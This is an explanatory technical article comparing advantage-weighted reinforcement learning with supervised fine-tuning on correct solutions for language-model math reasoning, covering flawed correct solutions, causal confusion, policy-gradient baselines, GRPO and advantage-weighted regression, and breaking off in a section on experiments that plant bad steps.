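# Why advantage-weighted reinforcement learning can be more robust than imitating correct examples alone

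## Imitation, reward and spurious features

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both train a language model further after it has learned to predict general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given responses, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses itself, an automatic check or a human judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Both methods can teach a model to solve more problems, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives it skills that hold up better on unfamiliar problems, and about why it would. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) argued that imitation reinforces faulty steps in otherwise correct solutions,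 and that a model can unlearn these steps through reinforcement learning that also uses wrong solutions. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to having eight times as much training data.

### A word problem and its solutions

One of their examples is a grade-school word problem. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100, and she has half of the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. The task is to find how much more she needs. She starts with $50, receives $15 + $30 = $45, and is $5 short.

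A language model answers by sampling. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In this role the model is a policy, π: a probability distribution over next steps, given the problem and the text so far. If x is the problem and y₁, …, yₙ are the steps of a solution, each roughly a sentence or a calculation, then

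π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Sampling several solutions to the same problem gives different results. A short program extracts the final number from each solution and compares it with the known answer. Solutions that match get a reward of 1 and are called positive samples, while the rest get 0 and are called negative samples. The intermediate steps don't affect the reward.

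Responses are on-policy data if the current model sampled them, and off-policy data if they came from another model, a person or an older version of the model. Nathan Lambert notes in the RLHF Book's *Definitions* that people who work on preference tuning use "on-policy" more loosely, for samples from the model as it was when tuning began. Most samples in Setlur and colleagues' experiments are on-policy only in this looser sense.

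In one positive sample for Betty's problem, the fine-tuned model calculates that the grandparents gave 30 dollars and that Betty received 45 in all. It then writes that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, which is false and is not used in any later step. Next, it halves 100 to get 50, subtracts 45 and answers 5. The program finds a 5 and awards the full reward.

Supervised fine-tuning on this solution minimises the loss

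−log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

The sum includes a term for the doubling step, which it treats the same way as the subtraction that yields the answer. Minimising the loss therefore makes the model more likely to double the price in similar problems. Filtering by final answer does not help. In rejection fine-tuning, the model imitates its own samples that passed the check, and Betty's solution is still among them.

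### Value, Q-value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe what is wrong with the doubling step. Let the state s be the problem plus the steps so far, and let a be a candidate next step. With a reward of 0 or 1, three quantities are enough:

- V(s), the value, is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer if it completes the solution from s.
- Q(s, a), the Q-value, is the probability that it does so after step a has joined the text.
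- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is the change in the chance of success that the step brings.

V is the average of Q over all the steps the policy might take next, so the advantages of those steps average to zero: a positive advantage means better than the policy's usual continuation. And because a step does nothing except lengthen the text, the Q-value of one step is the value of the state that follows it. The advantages along a solution therefore add up to the final reward minus the value at the start. With invented probabilities, Betty's solution might look like this:

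| Step | Chance of success before (V) | Chance of success after (Q) | Advantage (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 15 = 30 from the grandparents | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 30 + 15 = 45 received | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 100 × 2 = 200 needed | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| 100 / 2 = 50 needed | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| 50 − 45 = 5, the answer | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The advantages sum to 0.30, which is 1 − 0.70. When Setlur and colleagues estimated the real advantages for this solution, the doubling step did have a low one. In the invented numbers, the halving step scores highest, and much of its score comes from repairing the mistake.

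The Q-value alone would not be enough, because it can rank a harmful step above a helpful one. *StepWiser* (2025), on models that judge reasoning steps, gives the example of one step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and another that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The second step has the higher Q-value, but its advantage is −0.05, while the first step's is +0.40.

Researchers can't read these probabilities directly from a model, so they estimate them by stopping a solution at some point, sampling many completions and counting the correct ones. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) drew 50 completions at every step. In one geometry solution, the model twice raised the possibility that it had made a mistake, in similar wording. The first doubt, about the problem setup, left its chance of reaching the correct answer unchanged. The second, about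 the coordinates of a point, exposed a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Steps with a clear effect were relatively rare, and 50 completions is a small sample for detecting them, because an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

A statement's advantage also depends on the policy that completes the solution. A false statement has an advantage of about zero if the policy always recovers from it, and so does a true statement that the policy did not need.

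### How common are bad steps in correct solutions?

Solutions like Betty's are fairly common. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, defined a flawed positive as a solution with the right final answer and at least one logically invalid step. Using another language model as judge, they found that 20% to 40% of three models' correct solutions were flawed positives. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people read such solutions and sorted the failures into six types. Some are coincidences: a model "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is right. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks for |x|. Other solutions generalise from a few cases, assume something convenient, skip a condition such as x ≠ 0, or jump to the correct result with no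 derivation (the "miracle step" of the title). On 32 questions chosen because they provoke this behaviour, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates on ordinary questions are presumably lower.

Imitation passes such habits on. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same 500,000 or so problems, kept only solutions with correct answers, and trained the same student models on each set separately. Students of DeepSeek-R1 fitted their training data much more closely but did worse on new problems. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, averaged 29.5% over five benchmarks when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 50.5% when trained on gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept branching into new ideas without pursuing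 them, and the students picked up the habit. Dropping the most branch-heavy solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 set raised the students' scores by 3.6% on average, which is better evidence about the effect of branching than the comparison between the two teachers, since they differ in many other ways.

Whether a solution's final answer is correct is a poor guide to the quality of its steps, because correct solutions can contain bad steps and wrong solutions can contain good ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on either 22,222 correct solutions or 25,778 wrong ones, all from the same teacher. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The researchers think the models mainly learned to work through a problem in order, which a solution with a slip in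 it demonstrates nearly as well. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also found that wrong solutions can be useful to imitate, but accuracy fell steadily as the researchers put more errors into the training solutions.

### Causal confusion

Researchers in driving and robot control call one failure of imitation causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two identical networks learn to drive by copying a human driver. One network sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard blanked out. Both match the recordings well, but the first can do so by predicting braking from the light. On the road, the network that relies on the light waits for it to come on before braking, so it does not brake for a pedestrian.

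The lamp is a thought experiment, but the same pattern has appeared in real experiments. De Haan and colleagues cite results from a driving simulator in which one policy had access to the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out human driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it controlled the car, it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. They produced the same reversal in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. Testing a policy on more recordings cannot expose the fault, because the expert is in control in those recordings too.

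Reward can expose a policy's reliance on spurious features. The researchers trained a policy that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, ran versions that used different inputs, and favoured the inputs associated with high total reward. In two simple control tasks, tens of runs were enough to find the true causes of the expert's actions. The researchers tested this remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Some later researchers prefer to call the problem covariate shift, meaning that the policy's own actions lead it into situations the training data did not cover. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still count the problem, under either name, as "a standing hazard" of imitation.

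Setlur and colleagues apply the idea to text. Imitating Betty's solution makes the false doubling more likely, and it also trains the model to produce the valid halving step after the false one. The model may then learn to treat the false step as groundwork for the valid one. The arithmetic does not need the false step, just as the driver does not need the dashboard lamp. The analogy is a little loose, because the lamp has no influence on the driver, whereas the model that wrote Betty's solution had the false step in its context when it wrote the next one.

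### Two meanings of "spurious"

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) defines spurious features as those that do not generalise outside the training set. This definition covers two cases that reward affects very differently, and explaining why advantage-weighted reinforcement learning can be more robust than imitating correct examples alone depends on distinguishing them.

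A *reward-irrelevant feature* is a feature of the training responses, such as a style or a needless step, that does not help to earn the reward. Betty's doubling step is one, and so is the brake lamp, since watching it does not help anyone drive well. Imitation copies the feature because it is in the data. Reinforcement learning makes the feature less likely if it does harm, because its advantage is then negative. If the feature has no effect on the reward, its advantage is near zero and it may well remain.

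A *reward-predictive shortcut* earns reward on training problems and fails on others. Suppose that in every training problem about a price, the shopper already has half the money. The rule "halve the price and subtract the gifts" then earns full reward in training but fails when Betty has only a quarter of the money. Ovinnikov and Buhmann give the example of an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. The shortcut's advantage is correctly positive on the training problems, so reinforcement learning strengthens it, and better estimates of the advantage do not help. Mang and colleagues suspect that something similar causes miracle steps. When they made a model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of the problems on which it had produced a miracle step, against 63% for other kinds of flawed solution. This suggests that the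 model partly remembers answers, and a check on the final answer rewards memory as well as reasoning.

Reinforcement learning does not always remove bad steps. Setlur and colleagues warn that if a model has repeated a needless step so often that nearly all its successful solutions contain it, sampling may assign the step a high advantage, and further training would then entrench it. When Ding and colleagues trained a model with rewards for final answers only, its accuracy rose but the share of flawed solutions stayed near 30%.

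### Three meanings of "robust"

"Robust" is also ambiguous. It can mean accuracy on new problems of the same kind, such as another shopping problem with other names and numbers. Setlur and colleagues measured this and left transfer to other kinds of problem for future work. It can also mean accuracy under a changed distribution, where the problems are harder, differently worded or subject to different rules. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is about this second meaning. Or it can mean keeping old skills, so that a model trained on word problems can still write code or translate. A training method may do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

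### The question and four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why a model that learns from advantages might be more robust, in some of these senses, than one that only imitates correct solutions. The first is that comparing continuations that succeed with continuations that fail shows which steps matter, so training can strengthen those steps and weaken the rest. The second is that penalizing wrong answers may leave a model's various correct solutions intact, whereas copying a few of them would crowd out the others. The third is that training on the model's own samples prepares it for text it will actually produce and moves it less far from what it could already do. The fourth is that the two methods usually use different problems and responses, and this difference in data may matter more than the learning rule.

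## How imitating correct answers is related to advantage weighting

In their simplest forms, learning from advantages and imitating correct solutions make the same update on average, although all four explanations assume that the two methods differ. Any difference in robustness therefore has to come from other training choices: who wrote the solutions, how many of them are kept and reused in training, and how strongly the weights favour good steps.

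### Imitation as a policy gradient

Let p be the model's pass rate on a problem x, meaning the probability that a sampled response is correct. Since the reward R(y) is either 1 or 0, p is also the expected reward:

p = Σ π(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible responses y.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to raise p. The direction in which p rises fastest is its gradient, ∇p. Nobody can add up all possible responses, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the sum into an average over responses that the model samples:

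∇p = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π.

This is the basis of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The algorithm samples some responses, multiplies each one's ∇log π by its reward and moves the parameters along the average. If correct responses have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, only the correct responses contribute to the average. Each contributes ∇log π(y | x), which is also the step that supervised fine-tuning takes to imitate y. So with these rewards, one REINFORCE update is one step of imitation on the model's own correct samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization* (2025) likewise treats RAFT, a form of rejection fine-tuning, as a special case of REINFORCE.

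Rejection fine-tuning often averages over the correct samples only. The expected update is then ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p, so a problem that the model solves one time in twenty counts twenty times as much as it does in REINFORCE. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms differ in which increasing function of the pass rate they maximize. On a single problem, all these functions reach their maximum at the same pass rate. None of the algorithms can make progress on a problem if the model never samples a correct answer to it.

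### Subtracting a baseline

Nothing so far uses the wrong responses. The usual way to bring them in is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward. The probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, which means that E[∇log π(y | x)] = 0. For any b that does not depend on the sampled response,

E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)] = ∇p.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that when the baseline b equals the pass rate p, a correct response has weight 1 − p and a wrong one has weight −p. At a pass rate of 0.25, these weights are +0.75 and −0.25. The update then makes wrong responses less likely, but it raises the probability of correct ones less than it would without the baseline. These two changes cancel on average, so penalizing wrong responses does not add a new source of learning.

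A baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. Suppose a problem has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of the right one. At even odds, ∇log π is +0.5 for the right response and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a right sample contributes 0.5 to the gradient and a wrong one contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a right sample contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a wrong one contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the average is the same but the estimate no longer varies between samples.

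The pass rate is not always a good baseline, however. If the right response already has a probability of 0.9, subtracting 0.9 makes the updates eight times as noisy as using no baseline, because the rare wrong sample now causes a very large update. In this toy problem, a baseline of 0.1 would remove the noise. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the baseline that minimizes this noise in a more general case and finds that it depends on the size of each sample's gradient.

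The same identity holds at every step of a solution, and there it connects whole-response rewards to step advantages. The expected reward after step a in state s is Q(s, a), and V(s) can serve as the baseline, since it does not depend on which step the model takes. So

∇p = E[Σ A(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)], summed over the steps of the response.

In Betty's solution, the reward of 1 for the correct answer makes the false doubling step more likely, along with the rest of the solution. But the model will also produce solutions in which the doubling leads to a wrong answer. Averaged over all these solutions, the push on that step is proportional to its advantage, which is −0.30 in the invented numbers. With enough fresh samples, a reward for the final answer therefore already assigns credit to individual steps. Estimating step advantages separately can make this credit far less noisy, but it does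 not change the average direction of learning.

### Samples from another policy

Language models rarely train only on samples from their current policy. Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates on one batch or let an older copy of the model generate the next batch while training continues. If μ is the policy that produced the samples and π is the policy being trained, subtracting a baseline b adds −b E_μ[∇log π] to the expected update, which is generally not zero. Moving along E_μ[∇log π] trains π to imitate all of μ's responses, right or wrong, so subtracting a baseline removes some of this imitation and lowering the baseline restores some of it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also notes that a baseline stops being neutral off-policy.

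AsymRE, a method from Meta, uses this effect by setting the baseline below the average reward. At a pass rate of 0.25, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weight on correct answers from +0.75 to +0.85 and the weight on wrong answers from −0.25 to −0.15. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits the resulting loss into the ordinary REINFORCE loss and a term that imitates the older policy's responses. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret the shift as pessimism, which means staying close to the data to avoid overrating responses that rarely appear in it. With old samples, how strongly wrong answers are penalized therefore affects what the model learns.

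The standard correction for old samples multiplies each response by its importance weight, π(y | x)/μ(y | x), which restores the on-policy average exactly. But the weight is a product over all the tokens in a response, so it can become extreme. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the old model did, the weight is about 21,000. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of off-policy updates without a further penalty, only weights of this form can leave the optimal policy unchanged.

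Solutions written by a person or a stronger model are even further from the policy being trained. *GFT* (2026) nevertheless rewrites imitation of such a solution, y*, as an on-policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the model reproduces y* exactly and 0 otherwise, and the importance weight is 1/π(y* | x). *GFT* concludes that supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance. The algebra is right, but the variance comes from a procedure that nobody uses, in which the model keeps sampling until it happens to reproduce y*. Supervised fine-tuning is given y* directly. The reward is the more useful part of the comparison, because it is 0 for every other correct solution.

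*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a baseline equal to the pass rate, p, to this kind of imitation. With no wrong samples to balance it, the baseline only multiplies each solution's weight by 1 − p. A problem the model solves 90% of the time then counts a ninth as much as one it solves 10% of the time.

Filtering the model's own samples can have a similar effect. If a trainer subtracts the pass rate p from each reward and then discards the wrong samples, the expected update is (1 − p)∇p. On each problem, this update points in the same direction as ∇p, but easy problems get less weight. Filters that discard some of the correct solutions can be more harmful because they can also change the update's direction.

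### Normalising within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares them with one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the advantage of response i as

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

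If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing.

This advantage is a score for a whole response. Every step gets the same number, so Betty's false doubling would get +1.73, as would the steps that solve the problem. The advantage gives credit to individual steps only on average, over many samples.

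Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each problem gets. Davis and Recht worked out what GRPO maximises in the idealised case of very large groups. The table compares GRPO with the two updates above. The last three columns give the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p.

| Update | Function of p that it climbs | Factor at p = 0.05 | Factor at p = 0.5 | Factor at p = 0.95 |
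|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over correct samples only | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

Imitating correct samples puts most weight on the hardest problems, while GRPO emphasises both the hardest and the easiest. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either to directly maximising p, the probability of a correct answer. A flexible enough model would end up solving every problem whichever function it was trained to maximise, and they say the practical effect of the choice on a mixed set of problems is hard to predict. In experiments, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on correct samples alone was competitive with GRPO.

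### How filtering reweights individual steps

These results concern a single update. Rejection fine-tuning usually collects its samples once and then trains the model to fit them, so what the model would learn by fitting them perfectly also matters.

Take all the model's samples that pass through a state s, and keep those that end in a correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the share of them that took step a is

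P(a | s, correct) = π(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s) = π(a | s) (1 + A(s, a)/V(s)).

Training a model on its own correct solutions is a mild form of advantage weighting. Steps with a positive advantage are more common among the correct solutions than among all solutions, and steps with a negative advantage are less common. Imitating the correct solutions therefore shifts the model towards better steps without requiring advantage estimates.

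In the invented numbers for Betty's problem, the doubling step lowers the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.55. If the model doubles the price in 10% of the samples that reach that point, the doubling appears in only 10% × 0.55/0.85 ≈ 6.5% of the correct ones. Imitating all the correct samples, in their natural proportions, would therefore make the mistake rarer. Imitation can still reinforce the spurious step when the model trains on only one or two correct solutions. If one of them happens to contain the doubling, the model sees the step in half or all of its examples, and nothing in the data indicates that the step usually does harm.

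For the same advantage, the shift is larger on harder problems. An advantage of +0.1 doubles a step's probability when V is 0.1 but raises it by only 11% when V is 0.9. Filtering is therefore fairly selective on problems the model usually fails and barely selective on problems it usually solves, even if its solutions to those contain many needless steps.

### Exponential weights

Advantage-weighted regression replaces the factor 1 + A/V with one whose strength the trainer can choose. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived it by asking for the best policy within a limited distance of the policy μ that produced the data. They measured distance by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. At each state, the problem is to

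maximise Σ π(a | s) A(s, a), subject to Σ π(a | s) log[π(a | s)/μ(a | s)] ≤ ε.

To solve it, attach a price β to the distance and maximise Σ πA − β Σ π log(π/μ). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one step to another brings no gain, so A − β log(π/μ) must have the same value for every step. Solving for π gives

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A small β makes distance cheap, so the best steps take nearly all the probability. With a large β the policy hardly moves. In that case exp(A/β) is close to 1 + A/β, which has the same form as the weight from Bayes' rule with β in place of V. When advantages are small, imitating all correct samples is therefore almost the same as exponential weighting with β = V.

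A neural network can approach π* by ordinary supervised learning. Training maximises the average of exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a | s) over the steps in the data, which is the imitation objective with a weight on each step. Peng and colleagues also capped very large weights to keep updates from exploding. Their objective omits Z(s), which doesn't change the best distribution at any one state but does change how much each state counts. The average weight at a state is Z(s), which is 1 if all the steps there are equally good and larger if they differ. Training therefore puts more weight on the points in a solution where the choice of step matters most.

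Since exp(A/β) is always positive, advantage-weighted regression never directly lowers a sampled step's probability. At β = 0.1, Betty's doubling step has a weight of exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 and the halving step a weight of exp(3.5) ≈ 33. The doubling step becomes less likely only because other steps from the same state have larger weights and the probabilities must sum to 1. If the data contain no other step from that state, the model still learns to copy the doubling, but more slowly. A policy gradient lowers the probability of the doubling step, whose advantage is −0.30, even when it is the only sample. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, also directly lowers the rejected response's probability. However, Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO on suitably built pairs of steps has the same optimum as advantage-weighted regression.

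In the theorem, "advantage-weighted reinforcement learning" means this objective applied to steps that the fine-tuned model samples. Like rejection fine-tuning, it is a form of imitation, but it uses wrong solutions as well as correct ones, so a good step in a failed solution can receive a large weight.

Some practitioners prefer to avoid negative weights. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) used advantage-weighted regression in a robot system that won the simulation round of a garment-folding competition against 61 other teams. Larchenko applied the weights by loading high-advantage moments more often during training, instead of multiplying the loss by them. He reasoned that valid robot movements are a tiny part of all possible movements, so pushing the policy away from a bad one will mostly produce nonsense, while reweighting only shifts probability among movements the policy already makes.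 The drawback is that the policy discovers little that is new. Larchenko calls this preference a subjective bet, and he ran few controlled comparisons. His argument also applies only partly to language models, because they choose from a fixed list of tokens instead of a continuous range of movements.

The exponential solution also makes it possible to learn from old samples without importance weights. If the objective is the reward minus a penalty β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before training, then the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β). For this policy, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response. If the baseline equals that constant, every term in the update is zero at the optimum, whichever policy generated the responses. Cao and colleagues proved that this combination of KL penalty and baseline is the only alternative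 to importance weights in the class of updates they studied.

### A direct step and a detour

Suppose at some point in a solution the model takes either a direct step or a detour, each with probability 0.5. The direct step leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the detour 30% of the time. The value of the state is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the advantage is +0.3 for the direct step and −0.3 for the detour. The table shows the policy that results from perfectly fitting different training sets or weights.

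| What the model fits | Direct step | Detour | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution of each kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| All correct samples | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

Among 100 samples there will be about 45 correct solutions with the direct step and 15 with the detour. That ratio is the only evidence against the detour. A trainer who removes near-duplicates and keeps one solution of each kind discards this evidence, so the model can't learn which step is better. Setlur and colleagues used a similar procedure for rejection fine-tuning, drawing 100 samples per problem and keeping at most four correct, varied solutions. Variety may help in other ways, but this kind of selection could cause some of the harm that researchers attribute to imitation.

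Keeping all the correct samples gives nearly the same result as exponential weights at β = 0.5. As long as the success rates stay fixed, each round of sampling and imitation triples the odds of the direct step, raising its probability to 0.9 after two rounds and 0.96 after three. Repeated policy-gradient updates have the same limit, a policy that always takes the direct step. So rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples in every round can, in principle, reach the same policy as reinforcement learning.

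Exponential weighting with a small β reaches that result in one round, but only if the advantages are known. A trainer with a single completion for each step sees a reward of 1 or 0 rather than the step's average reward of 0.9 or 0.3. Exponentiating that raw reward gives every correct sample the weight exp(1/β) and every wrong one the weight 1, up to a common factor. At β = 0.5, the direct step gets about 0.70 of the probability. As β shrinks, the relative weight of wrong samples approaches zero and the direct step's share rises toward 0.75, the result of plain filtering, but never exceeds it. To do better, the trainer has to average over several completions, or learn a model of the Q-value, before exponentiating.

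Sharp weights also magnify estimation errors. If a step's true success rate is 0.9, an estimate from ten completions has a standard error of about 0.095. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the step's weight by a factor of about 2.6.

### From reward-weighted regression to curated data

The idea of reinforcement learning as weighted imitation is older than large language models. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version in 1997, and Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal used reward-weighted regression to control robots in 2007. In the form that Peng and colleagues give, each round samples actions from the current policy and then fits a new policy to them, with weights exp(R/β) that depend on the total reward R and include no baseline. Leaving out the baseline V doesn't change the best policy for a single state, because exp(R/β) and exp((R − V)/β) differ there only by a constant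 factor, but it does change how much each state counts relative to the others. At β = 0.1, a state with a value of 0.9 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a value of 0.1, so the policy learns mostly from situations that it already handles well.

Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, weighted examples from logs of past behaviour by their exponentiated advantage. Peng and colleagues (2019) combined advantage weights with a store of samples from earlier policies. Their method scored 0.78 out of 1 on a simulated humanoid cartwheel, against 0.03 for reward-weighted regression, although the two methods tied at 0.86 on a simulated dog's trot. Removing only the baseline from their method noticeably reduced performance. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) generalised the idea in the essay *Reinforcement learning is supervised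 learning on optimized data*.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, brought this line of work to language models. Suppose a reference policy π_ref produced some responses and a filter kept the good ones. With importance weights, the expected reward of a new policy π is the average of (π/π_ref)R over the reference policy's responses. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x,

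expected reward of π ≥ E_ref[R (1 + log(π/π_ref))] = E_ref[R log π] + constant.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the right-hand side is the supervised objective on the filtered responses, up to constants. Imitating the filtered responses therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound is exact when π equals π_ref and loosens as training moves π away from π_ref.

The paper's toy example has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time and the right one always does, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. The filtered data contain twice as many right pulls as left ones, so imitation learns to pull right two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. Always pulling right would give an average reward of 1, but imitation cannot reach that policy because it has to give some probability to every success in the data, including the lucky left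 pulls. If it gave them zero probability, the lower bound would be minus infinity.

Qin and Springenberg correct this by weighting each kept response by q/π_ref, where q is a recent copy of the model in training. If q were the current model itself, the update would be exactly the policy gradient, even without the wrong responses, because their reward is zero. The weights do depend on how often the reference policy tried each option. In the toy example, the model trained this way learns to pull right every time. In practice the weights would vary too much, so the researchers clip and smooth them.

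They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 curated solutions. The weighted method scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, against 56.7% for plain imitation of the same solutions, a difference of three problems. The experiment also fits the theory only loosely, because Google's Gemini wrote the original solutions and the researchers, who had no access to its probabilities, used the starting Qwen model as π_ref. In a later comparison in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the weighted method did less well than the method that paper proposed.

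*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced dynamic fine-tuning, a related method that weights imitation by the model's own probability of the text, without dividing by π_ref. The weights therefore favour whatever is already common. If the reference policy in the lever example had pulled left 90% of the time, about 82% of the successes would be left pulls, and weighting them by the model's own probability would strengthen its preference for the left lever, which is the worse one. The importance-weighted version would still favour the right lever.

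Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that dynamic fine-tuning can drift as training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Dynamic fine-tuning on 10,000 mathematics solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score to 27.8%, compared with 16.7% for plain imitation. On 10,000 medical questions, however, it left LLaMA-2-7B at 29.2%, below its score of 31.4% before fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty that kept the model near its starting point raised the medical score to 42.0% and the mathematics score to 28.8%. None of these methods used wrong answers, so changing the weights on correct solutions and limiting how far the model moves can make a large difference without them.

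## The view that wrong answers reveal which steps matter

A correct solution does not show which of its steps led to the answer, however much weight it gets in training. Setlur and colleagues argued that wrong solutions supply this missing information. If a model often fails after taking one step but rarely fails after taking a different step from the same point, training can favour the second. The claim that advantage-weighted reinforcement learning is more robust than imitating correct examples alone comes from their paper, which supports it with experiments and a theorem about pairs of steps. However, the algorithm behind the main results follows the theorem only loosely.

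### Where imitation stalls

The researchers trained two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, on problems from two datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems like Betty's, and MATH contains harder competition problems. Each has about 7,500 training problems. To get more, the researchers showed GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro a real problem with its solution and asked for a similar problem with a worked answer. GPT-4 supplied about five-sixths of this synthetic data. The researchers assumed that the answers were right and removed only duplicates, badly formatted solutions and obvious failures.

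Imitating these solutions improved accuracy slowly. The test error rate fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic problems. Doubling the data therefore removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. If the trends held, halving the errors would take about 100 times as many problems on GSM8K and a million times as many on MATH.

Rejection fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on self-written correct solutions worked as well as imitating GPT-4 and Gemini on twice as many problems. But adding more of these solutions soon stopped helping. When the researchers fixed the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and raised the number of solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

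They attribute the plateau to bad steps in solutions that pass the answer check. The plateau alone does not establish this, because a model trained on six solutions to each of the same 8,000 problems may instead be overfitting them.

### Planting bad steps

To test their explanation, Setlur and colleagues made bad steps more common in the training data. They searched the model's wrong solutions for steps after which most completions failed, and inserted them at random places in correct solutions. In one of the resulting solutions, "Keven is 2 pounds" appears after the calculation that Kevin's empty briefcase weighs 4 pounds, and the final answer is still right. Every solution in this training set would pass a check of its final answer.

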